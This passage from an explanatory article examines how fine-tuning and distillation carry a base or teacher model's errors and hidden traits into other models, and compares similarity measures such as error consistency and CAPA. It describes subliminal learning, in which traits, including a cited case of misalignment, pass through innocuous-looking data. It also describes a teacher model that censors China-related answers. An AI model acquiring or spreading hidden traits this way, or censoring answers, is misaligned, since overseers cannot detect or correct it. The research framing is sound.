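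A model's distance from its base, measured by KL divergence on the new task, may also predict how many of its old abilities it loses. *RL's Razor* (2025) found this relationship regardless of training method, and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it moved the model less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an $R^2$ of 0.96 for the relationship. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which notes that this evidence came mostly from synthetic tasks, found a correlation of only 0.52 in its own tests. That corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.27, so the distance is useful only as an indicator.

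### Rivers and sandwiches

The clearest experiments on what fine-tuning can and can't change concern metaphors. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied why language models give such similar replies to open-ended requests and when in training this begins. They looked at two model families with published intermediate stages: OLMo 3, which its developers pretrained from scratch, and Tulu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. For each of 100 open-ended prompts, they collected 50 replies from a model, turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity over all pairs of replies (1 means identical).

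After supervised fine-tuning, the first training stage, the four models already had average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.81. After preference training and reinforcement learning, the scores were between 0.81 and 0.84. Most of the similarity was therefore present before training used any reward, although the later stages raised the smaller Tulu model's average from 0.71 to 0.81. Nearly the same prompts drew the most uniform replies at every stage.

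Supervised fine-tuning might create the sameness, or it might bring out preferences that the base already had. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama-3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 metaphors used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images the researchers expected for them. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. Time was usually a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map, while hope had no clear favourite. The training had supplied the format, but the images must have come from the base.

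Next they added one metaphor per topic to the training data, using the same request as in the later test. In separate runs, the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, its second favourite, its sixth favourite, or a food that it had never produced for that topic. Adding the favourite raised that image's average share over the five topics from 39% to 69%, with final shares between 48% and 92%. The sixth favourite reached only between 1% and 12%. The models did not learn the food images at all. One trained on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon" still answered with a river 48% of the time.

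Fortier and colleagues had used adapters in all these experiments, so they repeated the favourite-image and food runs with full fine-tuning. The favourite's share rose for four of the five topics, and the foods again appeared in none of the samples. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one.

Their own follow-up shows that this claim is too strong. When they put several copies of the sandwich metaphor for time into the training data, five to seven were enough for the model to learn it. Even the "single" example was seen fourteen times, because training went through the data that many times. So the base's preferences seem to determine how many examples a change needs, with one being enough to strengthen what the model already favours and several times as many needed to teach it something foreign.

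The base models also favoured certain comparisons without any fine-tuning. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the request, Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87% of its replies. But it most often compared language to a bridge, whereas the fine-tuned version most often compared it to a map. A base model apparently holds several strong associations, and the fine-tuning or the prompt helps determine which one appears. Two models fine-tuned from the same base could therefore inherit the same associations and still show different ones.

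These experiments tested metaphors rather than errors, and they fine-tuned one small model on five topics. A favoured wrong answer seems likely to behave like a favoured metaphor, but nobody has shown this by planting corrections in the same way.

### Training that does change the errors

Heavier training does change which questions a model gets wrong. When Harmon and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions or to reason step by step, many wrong answers had become right, mostly in maths and logic. There were losses too, especially in questions about culture and general knowledge. The researchers subtracted the changes that guessing alone would produce. On questions with $k$ options, the expected share of answers that go from right to wrong by luck is

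$$\frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\text{after}}),$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy. For a model that scores 70% both times on four-option questions, that is 3%.

Training on large amounts of narrow data had the worst effects. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on a great many programming solutions, lost many right answers in other subjects and gained few. Some of these losses are superficial. When the options were numbers, the model would answer with the number instead of the option's letter, which was marked wrong. Continued pretraining on code or maths, as in Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, caused low to moderate losses across subjects, with greater losses in the maths models, and rarely improved anything outside the new field. Larger models generally lost less.

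*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also found that after reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, models gave wrong answers to between 6.1% and 16% of the questions that their base had answered correctly, even though their overall scores had gone up. Many answers switched back and forth between right and wrong across saved checkpoints. The model probably gives right and wrong answers to these questions nearly equal probability, so a small change to its weights is enough to switch the answer.

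Long reinforcement learning also changes more of the weights. Zhu and colleagues compared models trained from the same starting point. Three ordinary runs left 45–54% of the weights unchanged, while two versions of ProRL, a much longer run on a wide mix of subjects, left 36–38% unchanged. This makes a wider change in behaviour plausible, but these figures don't measure behaviour.

None of these counts shows how many errors survive intact. Harmon and colleagues recorded only whether an answer was right, not which wrong option the model chose. A model that still gets a question wrong after fine-tuning might have switched from option B to option C, and two sibling models confirm each other's mistake only if they choose the same option.

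Whether fine-tuning removes an error seems to depend less on the total amount of training than on how strongly the training affects that particular answer, compared with how strongly the base model prefers the wrong one. Light fine-tuning on other subjects leaves most errors in place. Training with a checker's reward or on a large body of new text can remove even strong preferences in the subjects it covers, but may cause new errors elsewhere. This suggests that Composer 2, which Cursor trained heavily on code, has lost many of the programming errors of its base, Kimi, but keeps most of Kimi's errors about medicine or history.

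Evidence of descent lasts longer in a model's weights than in its errors. The developers of Llemma, a mathematics model, continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as it was originally trained on. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) could still identify Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 from its weights alone. Proof of descent from a base therefore doesn't show how many of the base's errors a model still makes, especially in the subjects its developer trained it on most.

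## What does a distilled model take from its teacher?

Dogwood, the third product in the invented family, runs on its own base model, so it inherits none of Cedar's weights. Anything it takes from Cedar must come through the Cedar answers that Dogwood's maker bought. A fine-tuned model keeps its base's errors by default, but a student has to learn its teacher's errors, and how many it learns depends partly on how the developer sets up the training.

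### Probabilities, text and the student's own words

If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from before, added up over the reply. With $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p_S$ for the student's, $x$ for the prompt and $y_{<t}$ for the reply up to position $t$, it is

$$L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

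A developer who has only the teacher's text would ideally match its distribution over whole replies, by minimising $-\sum_y p_T(y \mid x) \log p_S(y \mid x)$. That sum runs over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it. The standard method, as described by Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, is to sample one reply $y^*$ from the teacher and minimise

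$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log p_S(y^* \mid x).$$

This kind of distillation is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. With only one reply per prompt, the training data doesn't show that the teacher might have answered differently. In one of Cui and Pei's experiments the students' replies varied less than the teacher's, but in another they varied very slightly more.

In on-policy distillation the student writes the reply and the teacher only scores it. The usual loss is

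$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S} \sum_t \log \frac{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

which rewards each token according to how much more probable the teacher finds it than the student does. The two models have swapped places compared with $L_{\text{prob}}$, so researchers call this reverse KL and the other forward KL. The attraction is that the student gets corrections in the situations it actually gets itself into.

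Those corrections get worse as the student's text gets longer. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a teacher finish competition maths problems that its student had begun. As the student's part got longer, the teacher solved fewer problems and its predictions became less certain. Training on replies of up to 9,000 tokens improved the students, but performance fell when the limit was 39,000. A student is therefore probably least like its teacher towards the end of a long answer.

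### Two students of one teacher

Suppose two companies each distil the same teacher into their own base model, and each student repeats any given teacher error with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Both students then repeat $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the teacher's errors, although neither was trained on the other's outputs. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of questions, a customer comparing the two products will find that both give the teacher's wrong answer on 6.4% of all questions.

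If two students each independently repeat a fraction $f$ of their teacher's errors, they have $f^2$ of those errors in common. This overlap shrinks quickly as the students imitate the teacher less closely. It is 25% at $f = 0.5$ and only 9% at $f = 0.3$.

The assumption of independence probably makes these figures too low. Some of the teacher's errors will be easier to copy than others, for instance because the teacher makes them every time. If both students copy exactly the same 80% of the errors, they share all of those, so the overlap is 80%. (It can't be below 60%, because two sets that each cover 80% of the errors must overlap by at least that much.)

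How much two students differ also depends on their starting weights. Cui and Pei distilled GPT-2, a small early language model, into 20 students with identical starting weights, using identical teacher outputs. They sampled 20 replies from each model and compared the average meaning of each model's replies. All the students were close to the teacher and nearly indistinguishable from one another. In a related experiment, they added a little random noise to the starting weights, and the students moved away from the teacher and from each other. Students built on different companies' base models start much further apart, so they should be nearer to the independent case. However, these experiments measured similarity of meaning, so they can't provide a value for $f$.

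Two models with the same accuracy can fail on different questions, so a student's accuracy doesn't show how closely it matches its teacher. In 2021 Samuel Stanton and colleagues found, mostly with image classifiers, that students often did well on the test while disagreeing with the teacher on many individual predictions, even when the student was large enough to copy the teacher exactly.

Student language models learn more than the answers they trained on. *Where Did This Sentence Come from?* traces the origin of individual reasoning steps in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and other teachers. On new problems, the students produced steps that came from the teacher rather than from their base model, and these steps plausibly explain some of their performance. A student that has learned its teacher's way of reasoning could repeat the teacher's mistakes on questions outside the training data.

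### When a particular error passes over

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by planting an error in the teachers. The task was to score eight products or reviews and return the scores as a list. They fine-tuned the teachers to end the list after the seventh score in about a fifth of their outputs. The students, which came from four model families, almost never made this error before distillation.

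Students fine-tuned on the teacher's text ended up making the teacher's error about as often as the teacher did. On-policy distillation with forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. With reverse KL, the average rise was under 0.05 points in every family.

Let $q$ be the teacher's probability of closing early, $p$ the student's, and $\eta$ the step size. If one treats the decision in isolation, each visit to it shifts the student's log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, by about

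$$2\eta\,(q - p) \quad \text{under forward KL,}$$

$$2\eta\, p(1-p)\left[\log\tfrac{q}{1-q} - \log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right] \quad \text{under reverse KL.}$$

The second expression contains a factor of $p$ because the student is scored only on what it writes. With $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.0007$, the shifts are about $0.4\eta$ and $0.008\eta$, a fifty-fold difference. To check that this was the cause, Li and colleagues scaled the reverse-KL update at that one decision to match the forward-KL update, changing nothing else. The student then picked up the error in both model pairs they tried. However, the formula predicts actual learning speed poorly because a real network's decisions share weights.

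Both losses are lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, errors included, so reverse KL delays the transfer of a rare error but doesn't prevent it. When training ran five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students came to make the error as often as the teacher, and the other five hardly made it. A student that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of its outputs picked it up within the original 42 steps. A student can also learn an error along with a useful correction. One student that often ran past the end of the list learned from the faulty teacher to stop, but it also learned to stop too early.

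Under reverse KL, the student therefore most easily learns the teacher's errors that it already makes occasionally. Unrelated models may well share some of these errors already, in which case distillation strengthens an existing overlap.

A student can also inherit its teacher's error without giving the same wrong answer. In another experiment, the teacher replaced a real product ID with a particular false one, ten tokens long. A student trained with forward KL learned to depart from the real ID, but not to write the teacher's false one. Two students of that teacher would both get the ID wrong, but their answers wouldn't match.

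Standard tests can miss this. Many evaluations take the most probable token at each step, and an error with a probability of 20% is rarely the most probable. Li and colleagues' Qwen3 students looked nearly perfect on such a test while making the teacher's error at its full rate in sampled outputs. However, the planted errors mostly depend on a single token. In a much longer run on maths problems, students trained with reverse KL adopted some of the teacher's natural phrases that they had never produced before, so the delay may not apply to ordinary habits.

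### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The list error was visible in the teacher's outputs. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire traits its training data doesn't show, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to owls, they took a fresh copy of the model, without the instruction, and fine-tuned it on the sequences. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. Code and written-out reasoning could also transmit traits. The effect did not appear between models with different starting weights.

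The researchers also proved a theorem that explains why shared starting weights help. A simplified version goes as follows. Teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training moves it by a small step $\delta_T$. Its output on some input then changes by about $J\delta_T$, where $J$ is the table of rates at which outputs change with the weights. The student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared distance between its output and the teacher's, which moves it by

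$$\delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_S \cdot \delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

On any input, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, never against it. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, the student's step can't reduce the student's own preference for them, at least to a first approximation. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign. The theorem gives the direction of a small step, but not how much of the trait the student acquires.

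Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" adds roughly the same vector to the teacher's internal calculations whatever the prompt, and that a student trained on numbers the teacher then generates learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The role of the vector also explains why some traits fail to transfer. Of 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5-7B, four had vectors that couldn't change the model's stated favourite even when added directly, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

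The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at a middle rank of the low-rank adapter, and that this rank differed between animals. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. A Qwen student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, and in 13% when the test used none, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

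Nief and colleagues saw the effect disappear under full fine-tuning, and so did Blank and colleagues. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did observe it under full fine-tuning, but in Pythia-160M, which is about a fortieth the size of the main Qwen model in the other two studies. Model size or training settings may explain the disagreement.

Unlike Cloud and colleagues, Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting weights, though it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and those students typically exceeded their own control by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, only 19% of students exceeded every control, and their typical gain was 0.8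 points. A few students gained far more, up to 61 points, so large transfer between different bases is unlikely but possible.

A shared base mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy runs, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students that shared a base with their teacher had no consistent advantage. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities covered every word in the vocabulary, including animal names. Leaving those names out of the loss removed most of the transfer. The students therefore learned much of the preference fairly directly from the probabilities, and filtering the text couldn't have stopped it. Reverse KL isn't reliable protection either, since Li and colleagues cite work in which it transferred subliminal misalignment more strongly than fine-tuning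 on text did.

Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way as preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher trained to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. When a student with the same base was trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, its counting accuracy rose above the base model's 26.6% but stayed far below the teacher's. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5% after the same training, against 9.3% for its control, although direct training could raise its accuracy to 80.9%. The student's traits may also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher with a favourite colour often made students favour related colours as well.

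Subliminal learning depends on a shared base, which makes its contribution to monoculture much less surprising, because two models with the same base already have most of their errors in common through their weights. Subliminal learning adds traits the teacher acquired later, so a product could pick up a competitor's quirks from harmless-looking data if both started from the same Qwen model.

### Likeness in how agents use tools

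These experiments all begin with a known teacher, but outsiders studying commercial models have only the models' behaviour as evidence. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of distillation in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The study ran 18 models from eight companies on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and compared each with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

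Any two agents that succeed at a task will look alike to some extent, because the task requires certain steps. To cancel a flight, every agent must call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the booking first. The researchers treated a tool as mandatory if every successful model used it on that task, and as optional if only some did. Optional-tool agreement is the share of optional tools that two models either both use or both skip. Including mandatory tools would have raised agreement between Claude and other companies' models by 12 points on average, and nearly hidden the gap between those models and Opus 4.1, which is related to Claude.

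Their overall score, Action Graph Similarity (AGS), averages optional-tool agreement with two other measures. One compares the agents' habits in ordering tool calls, such as checking a record after changing it or retrying a failed call. The other compares how the agents feed the result of one tool into the next. A separate score, Response Pattern Similarity (RPS), uses another language model to rate the similarity of the agents' wording from 1 to 5.

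Kimi-K2 in its thinking mode, which writes out reasoning before acting, was the most Claude-like model from another company. Its AGS was 82.7%, compared with 83.0% for Opus 4.1 and 76.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On optional tools alone, it agreed with Claude 82.6% of the time, more than Opus did (81.0%). Its wording was also the closest to Claude's, with an RPS of 3.65 compared with 2.70 for GPT-5, and both Kimi and Claude tended to use exclamations such as "Perfect!". Without the thinking mode, Kimi-K2's optional-tool agreement dropped to 70.2%, slightly below GPT-5's. A habit inherited from a teacher could depend on the mode in this way, but the score can also vary this much within one company's models.

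To test whether distillation changes the similarity score, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 200 recorded Claude sessions and measured how closely it resembled Claude and DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the training.

| | To Claude, before | To Claude, after | To R1, before | To R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Order of calls | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
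| Reuse of results | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| AGS | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The student's AGS with its teacher rose by 0.13, while its AGS with the control, R1, fell by about 0.05. General improvement at the task wouldn't explain both changes. RPS and a standard measure of graph similarity rose for both models, so they are worse at identifying a teacher. But two thirds of the AGS gain came from the reuse of results, and optional-tool agreement, the measure designed to reveal a teacher, rose by only 0.05. The rise in AGS is more convincing than the fall, because in a separate test, changing only the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into each choice of word) moved Kimi's AGS by about as much as the fall. The rise comes from a single student that trained on the same kind of task as the test.

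The controlled run shows that distillation can make an agent more like its teacher, but an agent that resembles Claude did not necessarily learn from it. All eight models compared with both Claude and GPT-5 were closer to Claude. DeepSeek-R1 was closer by nearly 8 points and Kimi by 6, although R1 came out months before Sonnet 4.5. R1 might have learned from an earlier Claude, or GPT-5 may behave unusually. The software around a model also affects how similar it looks to others. On 14 tasks, moving Claude and GPT-5 to a framework with instructions to combine actions and use efficient tools raised their optional-tool agreement from 0.21 to 0.76, with no change to either model.

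The evidence is also weakest for shared mistakes. On tasks that both models completed, Kimi agreed with Claude on optional tools far more than GPT-5 did (0.66 versus 0.20). On tasks that both failed, Kimi agreed slightly more with GPT-5 (0.39) than with Claude (0.36). Kimi and Claude were still the most similar pair in the order of their calls when both failed (0.83), so they may recover from errors in similar ways. These results are consistent with Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude, but they would look much the same if both companies had trained their agents on similar material.

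### A censored teacher and its uncensored students

CTGT, a company that builds models for finance and other regulated industries, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. DeepSeek's model refuses many questions that are sensitive in China or softens its answers. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) tests whether the student picked up this unwanted trait from an ordinary commercial distillation.

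The researchers wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a China-sensitive topic with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor in Ukraine. This distinguishes reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss famines in general. Four models from four American companies rated each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. On the 76 political pairs, the teacher, DeepSeek, scored 45.45 points higher on the Chinese topic than on its match. The version of GPT-OSS-120B distilled from DeepSeek did not pick up this censorship. Its gap was −1.39 points, compared with 0.43 for the original GPT-OSS-120B.

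The censorship had little chance of transferring. Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, acknowledged in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that the training data contained nothing sensitive about China and that the teacher and student started from different weights. He noted that research on subliminal learning predicts no transfer in that case. The method also limited the student's contact with the teacher, because the developers found the point where the student's reasoning went wrong and trained it with reverse KL on the next 100 tokens of a corrected continuation. A version of GPT-OSS-120B that learned from its own corrected answers did equally well on finance, so the student may have taken little of any kind from DeepSeek.

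The result is still useful to a bank that wants this sort of narrow distillation. But Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* points out that it covers only one pair of models and doesn't explain why the student didn't pick up the teacher's censorship. It also doesn't show what happens when the training prompts include history or politics, where the student could copy the teacher's evasions from the training text. CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a student built on Qwen, which would be a harder test if the two base models are related.

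### Which traits pass over

Whether a student picks up a trait from its teacher seems to depend mainly on whether the training signal contains it. A student built on any base model can learn an error that appears in the teacher's text, and it does so quickly if it trains on that text or on the teacher's probabilities through forward KL. On-policy training with reverse KL is slower to pass on errors the student almost never makes, but it quickly amplifies errors the student already makes occasionally. Traits that don't show in the text transfer strongly only if the teacher and student share a base model or the teacher's probabilities reveal the traits.

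When two companies distil the same teacher into different bases, how much their students share therefore probably depends most on how much their prompts overlap. If one company trains on answers about contract law and the other on answers about Python, their students have few chances to learn the same mistakes. If both train on answers to a broad sample of general questions, each student may learn a large share of the teacher's errors, and the overlap in those errors could approach the 64% of the worked example. Developers rarely publish these prompts, so an outsider has to compare the students' answers to find out how much they share.

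## How is the similarity of two models' outputs measured?

How similar two models' answers appear depends on what counts as a match. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, which isn't evidence that the models are related. When both are wrong, they may give the same wrong answer or different ones. The common measures treat these cases differently, and they also differ in their null model, the assumption about how often independent models would agree.

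Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions with four options, with these (invented) results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 740 | 60 |
| A wrong | 60 | 140 |

On 112 of the 140 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong option.

### Five measures on one set of answers

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, here $(740 + 112)/1{,}000 = 0.852$. It requires no answer key, and it shows how often replacing A with B would leave the answer unchanged. But it rises with accuracy. If two independent models are each right 80% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options, they agree on 65% of questions. At 95% accuracy, they agree on 90%.

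Raw agreement also doesn't show how likely a shared answer is to be correct. A and B are wrong on 112 of the 852 questions where they agree (13%), while A is wrong on 20% of all questions. Two models with the same accuracy but independent errors would be wrong on only 2% of the questions where they agreed.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image classifiers and people fail on the same pictures, so they needed a measure that allows for accuracy. Their error consistency ignores which answer each system gave and uses only whether it was right. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two accuracies and $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong,

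$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B).$$

This is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two human raters, applied to records of right and wrong answers. A score of 0 means the records match as often as those of independent models would, and 1 means they are identical. For A and B, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.88 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68, so $\kappa = 0.20/0.32 = 0.625$.

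Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two systems are equally accurate, this number is what one would see if B copied A's result, right or wrong, on 62.5% of the questions and had an independent 80% chance of being right on each of the others. It doesn't show that B actually copied A.

Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two records:

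$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}},$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the share of questions that both get right. Here it is $(0.74 - 0.64)/0.16 = 0.625$, the same as error consistency. The two match because A and B are equally accurate. Write $d$ for $p_{AB} - p_A p_B$, $a$ for $p_A(1-p_B)$ and $b$ for $p_B(1-p_A)$. A little algebra then gives

$$\kappa = \frac{d}{(a+b)/2}, \qquad \phi = \frac{d}{\sqrt{ab}}.$$

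Error consistency divides by the arithmetic mean of $a$ and $b$, and phi divides by their geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so phi is at least as far from zero as error consistency. The two measures are equal only when $p_A = p_B$ or when both measures are zero.

Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out of their comparison, citing earlier work that found it unsuitable as a measure of agreement. That is a fair objection if the question is whether two systems behave alike, since a gap in accuracy is itself a difference in behaviour. For someone who wants to combine several models' answers, though, phi is the more useful of the two, because the benefit of averaging depends on correlations. (A later section uses it to estimate how many independent opinions a set contains.)

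Neither error consistency nor phi depends on which wrong options the models pick. If A and B had picked their wrong options at random on the 140 questions that both got wrong, they would have matched on about 47 instead of 112, and both measures would still be 0.625.

Agreement when both are wrong is the share of those 140 questions on which the two models gave the same answer, $112/140 = 0.80$. With $k$ options, $k-1$ are wrong, so models that picked among the wrong options at random, with equal probability, would match with probability $1/(k-1)$, or 0.33 here. For one question set, in which questions have three to ten options and most have ten, Kim and colleagues averaged $1/(k-1)$ over the questions to get a chance level of 0.127.

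This makes figures from different tests hard to compare. The average agreement in that set was 0.423, which is 3.3 times chance. On the four-option questions it was about 0.60, only 1.8 times chance. But agreement on the four-option questions covered 40% of the possible distance from chance to 1, compared with 34% in the other set. Both calculations are valid, so it's best to report the agreement and the chance level together.

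*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes a version for classification that applies Cohen's kappa to the joint errors and takes the chance level from how often each system picks each label. In classification, the labels have fixed meanings, and two systems might both overuse "dog". The idea doesn't transfer well to multiple-choice tests, because the letter C means something different on every question.

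A more serious problem is that the rate of agreement when both models are wrong doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Two models that fail together on only five questions in a thousand, and give the same wrong answer on four of them, also score 0.80. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, divide the number of shared wrong answers by the number of cases in which at least one model is wrong. For A and B that gives $112/260 = 0.43$. This equals the chance that both fail if either does ($140/260 = 0.54$) multiplied by the chance that they then give the same wrong answer (0.80).

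### CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted one score that corrects for accuracy, separates different mistakes and makes use of the models' probabilities. Their Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) keeps the formula of error consistency and changes both of its ingredients. If $p_A(o)$ is the probability that A gives to option $o$ of a question, the observed agreement is the average over questions of

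$$\sum_{o} p_A(o)\, p_B(o),$$

which is how often the two would match if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_A\, \bar p_B + (1-\bar p_A)(1-\bar p_B)\,\overline{\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\right)},$$

where $\bar p$ is a model's average probability on the right option and the last factor is the average of $1/(k-1)$ over the questions.

If a service doesn't reveal these probabilities, one can use hard answers, giving probability 1 to the option the model chose and 0 to the rest. For A and B, the observed agreement is then the raw agreement, 0.852, and the expected agreement is $0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653$, so

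$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{0.852 - 0.653}{1 - 0.653} = 0.573.$$

When a question has only two options and each model gives a single answer rather than probabilities, there is only one wrong answer, and CAPA reduces to error consistency. Short free-form answers have no list of wrong options that models could agree on by chance, so Goel and colleagues set the expected agreement to the product of the two models' accuracies.

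Using probabilities can change the result greatly. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are "yes" and "no". The first model puts 90% and 80% on "yes", and the second puts 70% and 60%. Both models answer "yes" each time, so error consistency is 1. CAPA is only 0.21, because the models assign different probabilities and neither puts all its probability on one answer.

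That sensitivity can give closely related models a low score. Suppose a model puts 0.8 on the right option of every four-option question, splits the rest evenly, and is compared with an exact copy of itself. Observed and expected agreement are both 0.653, so CAPA is 0 even though the models are identical. The score is correct for answers drawn at random, because the copy's errors are then independent of the original's. This is an extreme case, since real models are more confident on some questions than others, but it shows that a low probabilistic CAPA is not evidence that two models are unrelated.

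The table compares A and B with two alternatives. In the middle column, each model still gets the same questions right and wrong but chooses its wrong answers at random. In the next column, the models are equally accurate and fully independent.

| Measure | A and B | Same records, random wrong options | Independent models | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.852 | 0.787 | 0.653 | How often do the models give the same answer? |
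| Error consistency | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | Do they fail on the same questions, beyond what their accuracies imply? |
| Phi | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | How strongly are their failures correlated? |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.33 | When both fail, do they make the same mistake? |
| CAPA, hard answers | 0.573 | 0.385 | 0 | Do their answers match more often than their accuracies imply? |

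The gap between 0.625 and 0.573 comes mostly from the 28 questions on which A and B gave different wrong answers. Error consistency counts these as agreement, while CAPA counts them as disagreement. The agreement expected by chance is lower under CAPA, which offsets part of the difference.

CAPA assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, which is doubtful because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou found that wrong answers from different models coincided up to 3.2 times as often as the $1/(k-1)$ that an even spread implies, so they estimate the chance level from the other models' answers to the same questions. The later question about difficulty covers whether to count agreement on tempting wrong options as similarity. In the worked example, raising the expected coincidence from a third to 60%, the average on Kim and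 colleagues' four-option questions, lowers CAPA only from 0.573 to 0.560. The change matters much more for agreement when both models are wrong, because the observed 0.80 is far less striking against an expected 0.60 than against 0.33.

The choice between chance-corrected scores may not matter much for ranking pairs of models. Tieman and Markou compared CAPA with their own measure of shared wrong answers on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.58 to 0.96 before correcting for chance and 0.93 to 1.00 afterwards. However, the values of different scores aren't interchangeable, so a CAPA of 0.5 can't be treated as equivalent to a phi of 0.5.

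### Replies with no answer key

Much of what people ask of models has no list of options. For essays, advice or metaphors, researchers usually turn to embeddings, the lists of numbers that Fortier and colleagues used to compare replies. An embedding model produces these lists, and texts it treats as similar get similar ones. The similarity of two replies with lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

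$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

To compare two models, one collects many replies from each to the same prompt and averages the cosine over all cross-model pairs.

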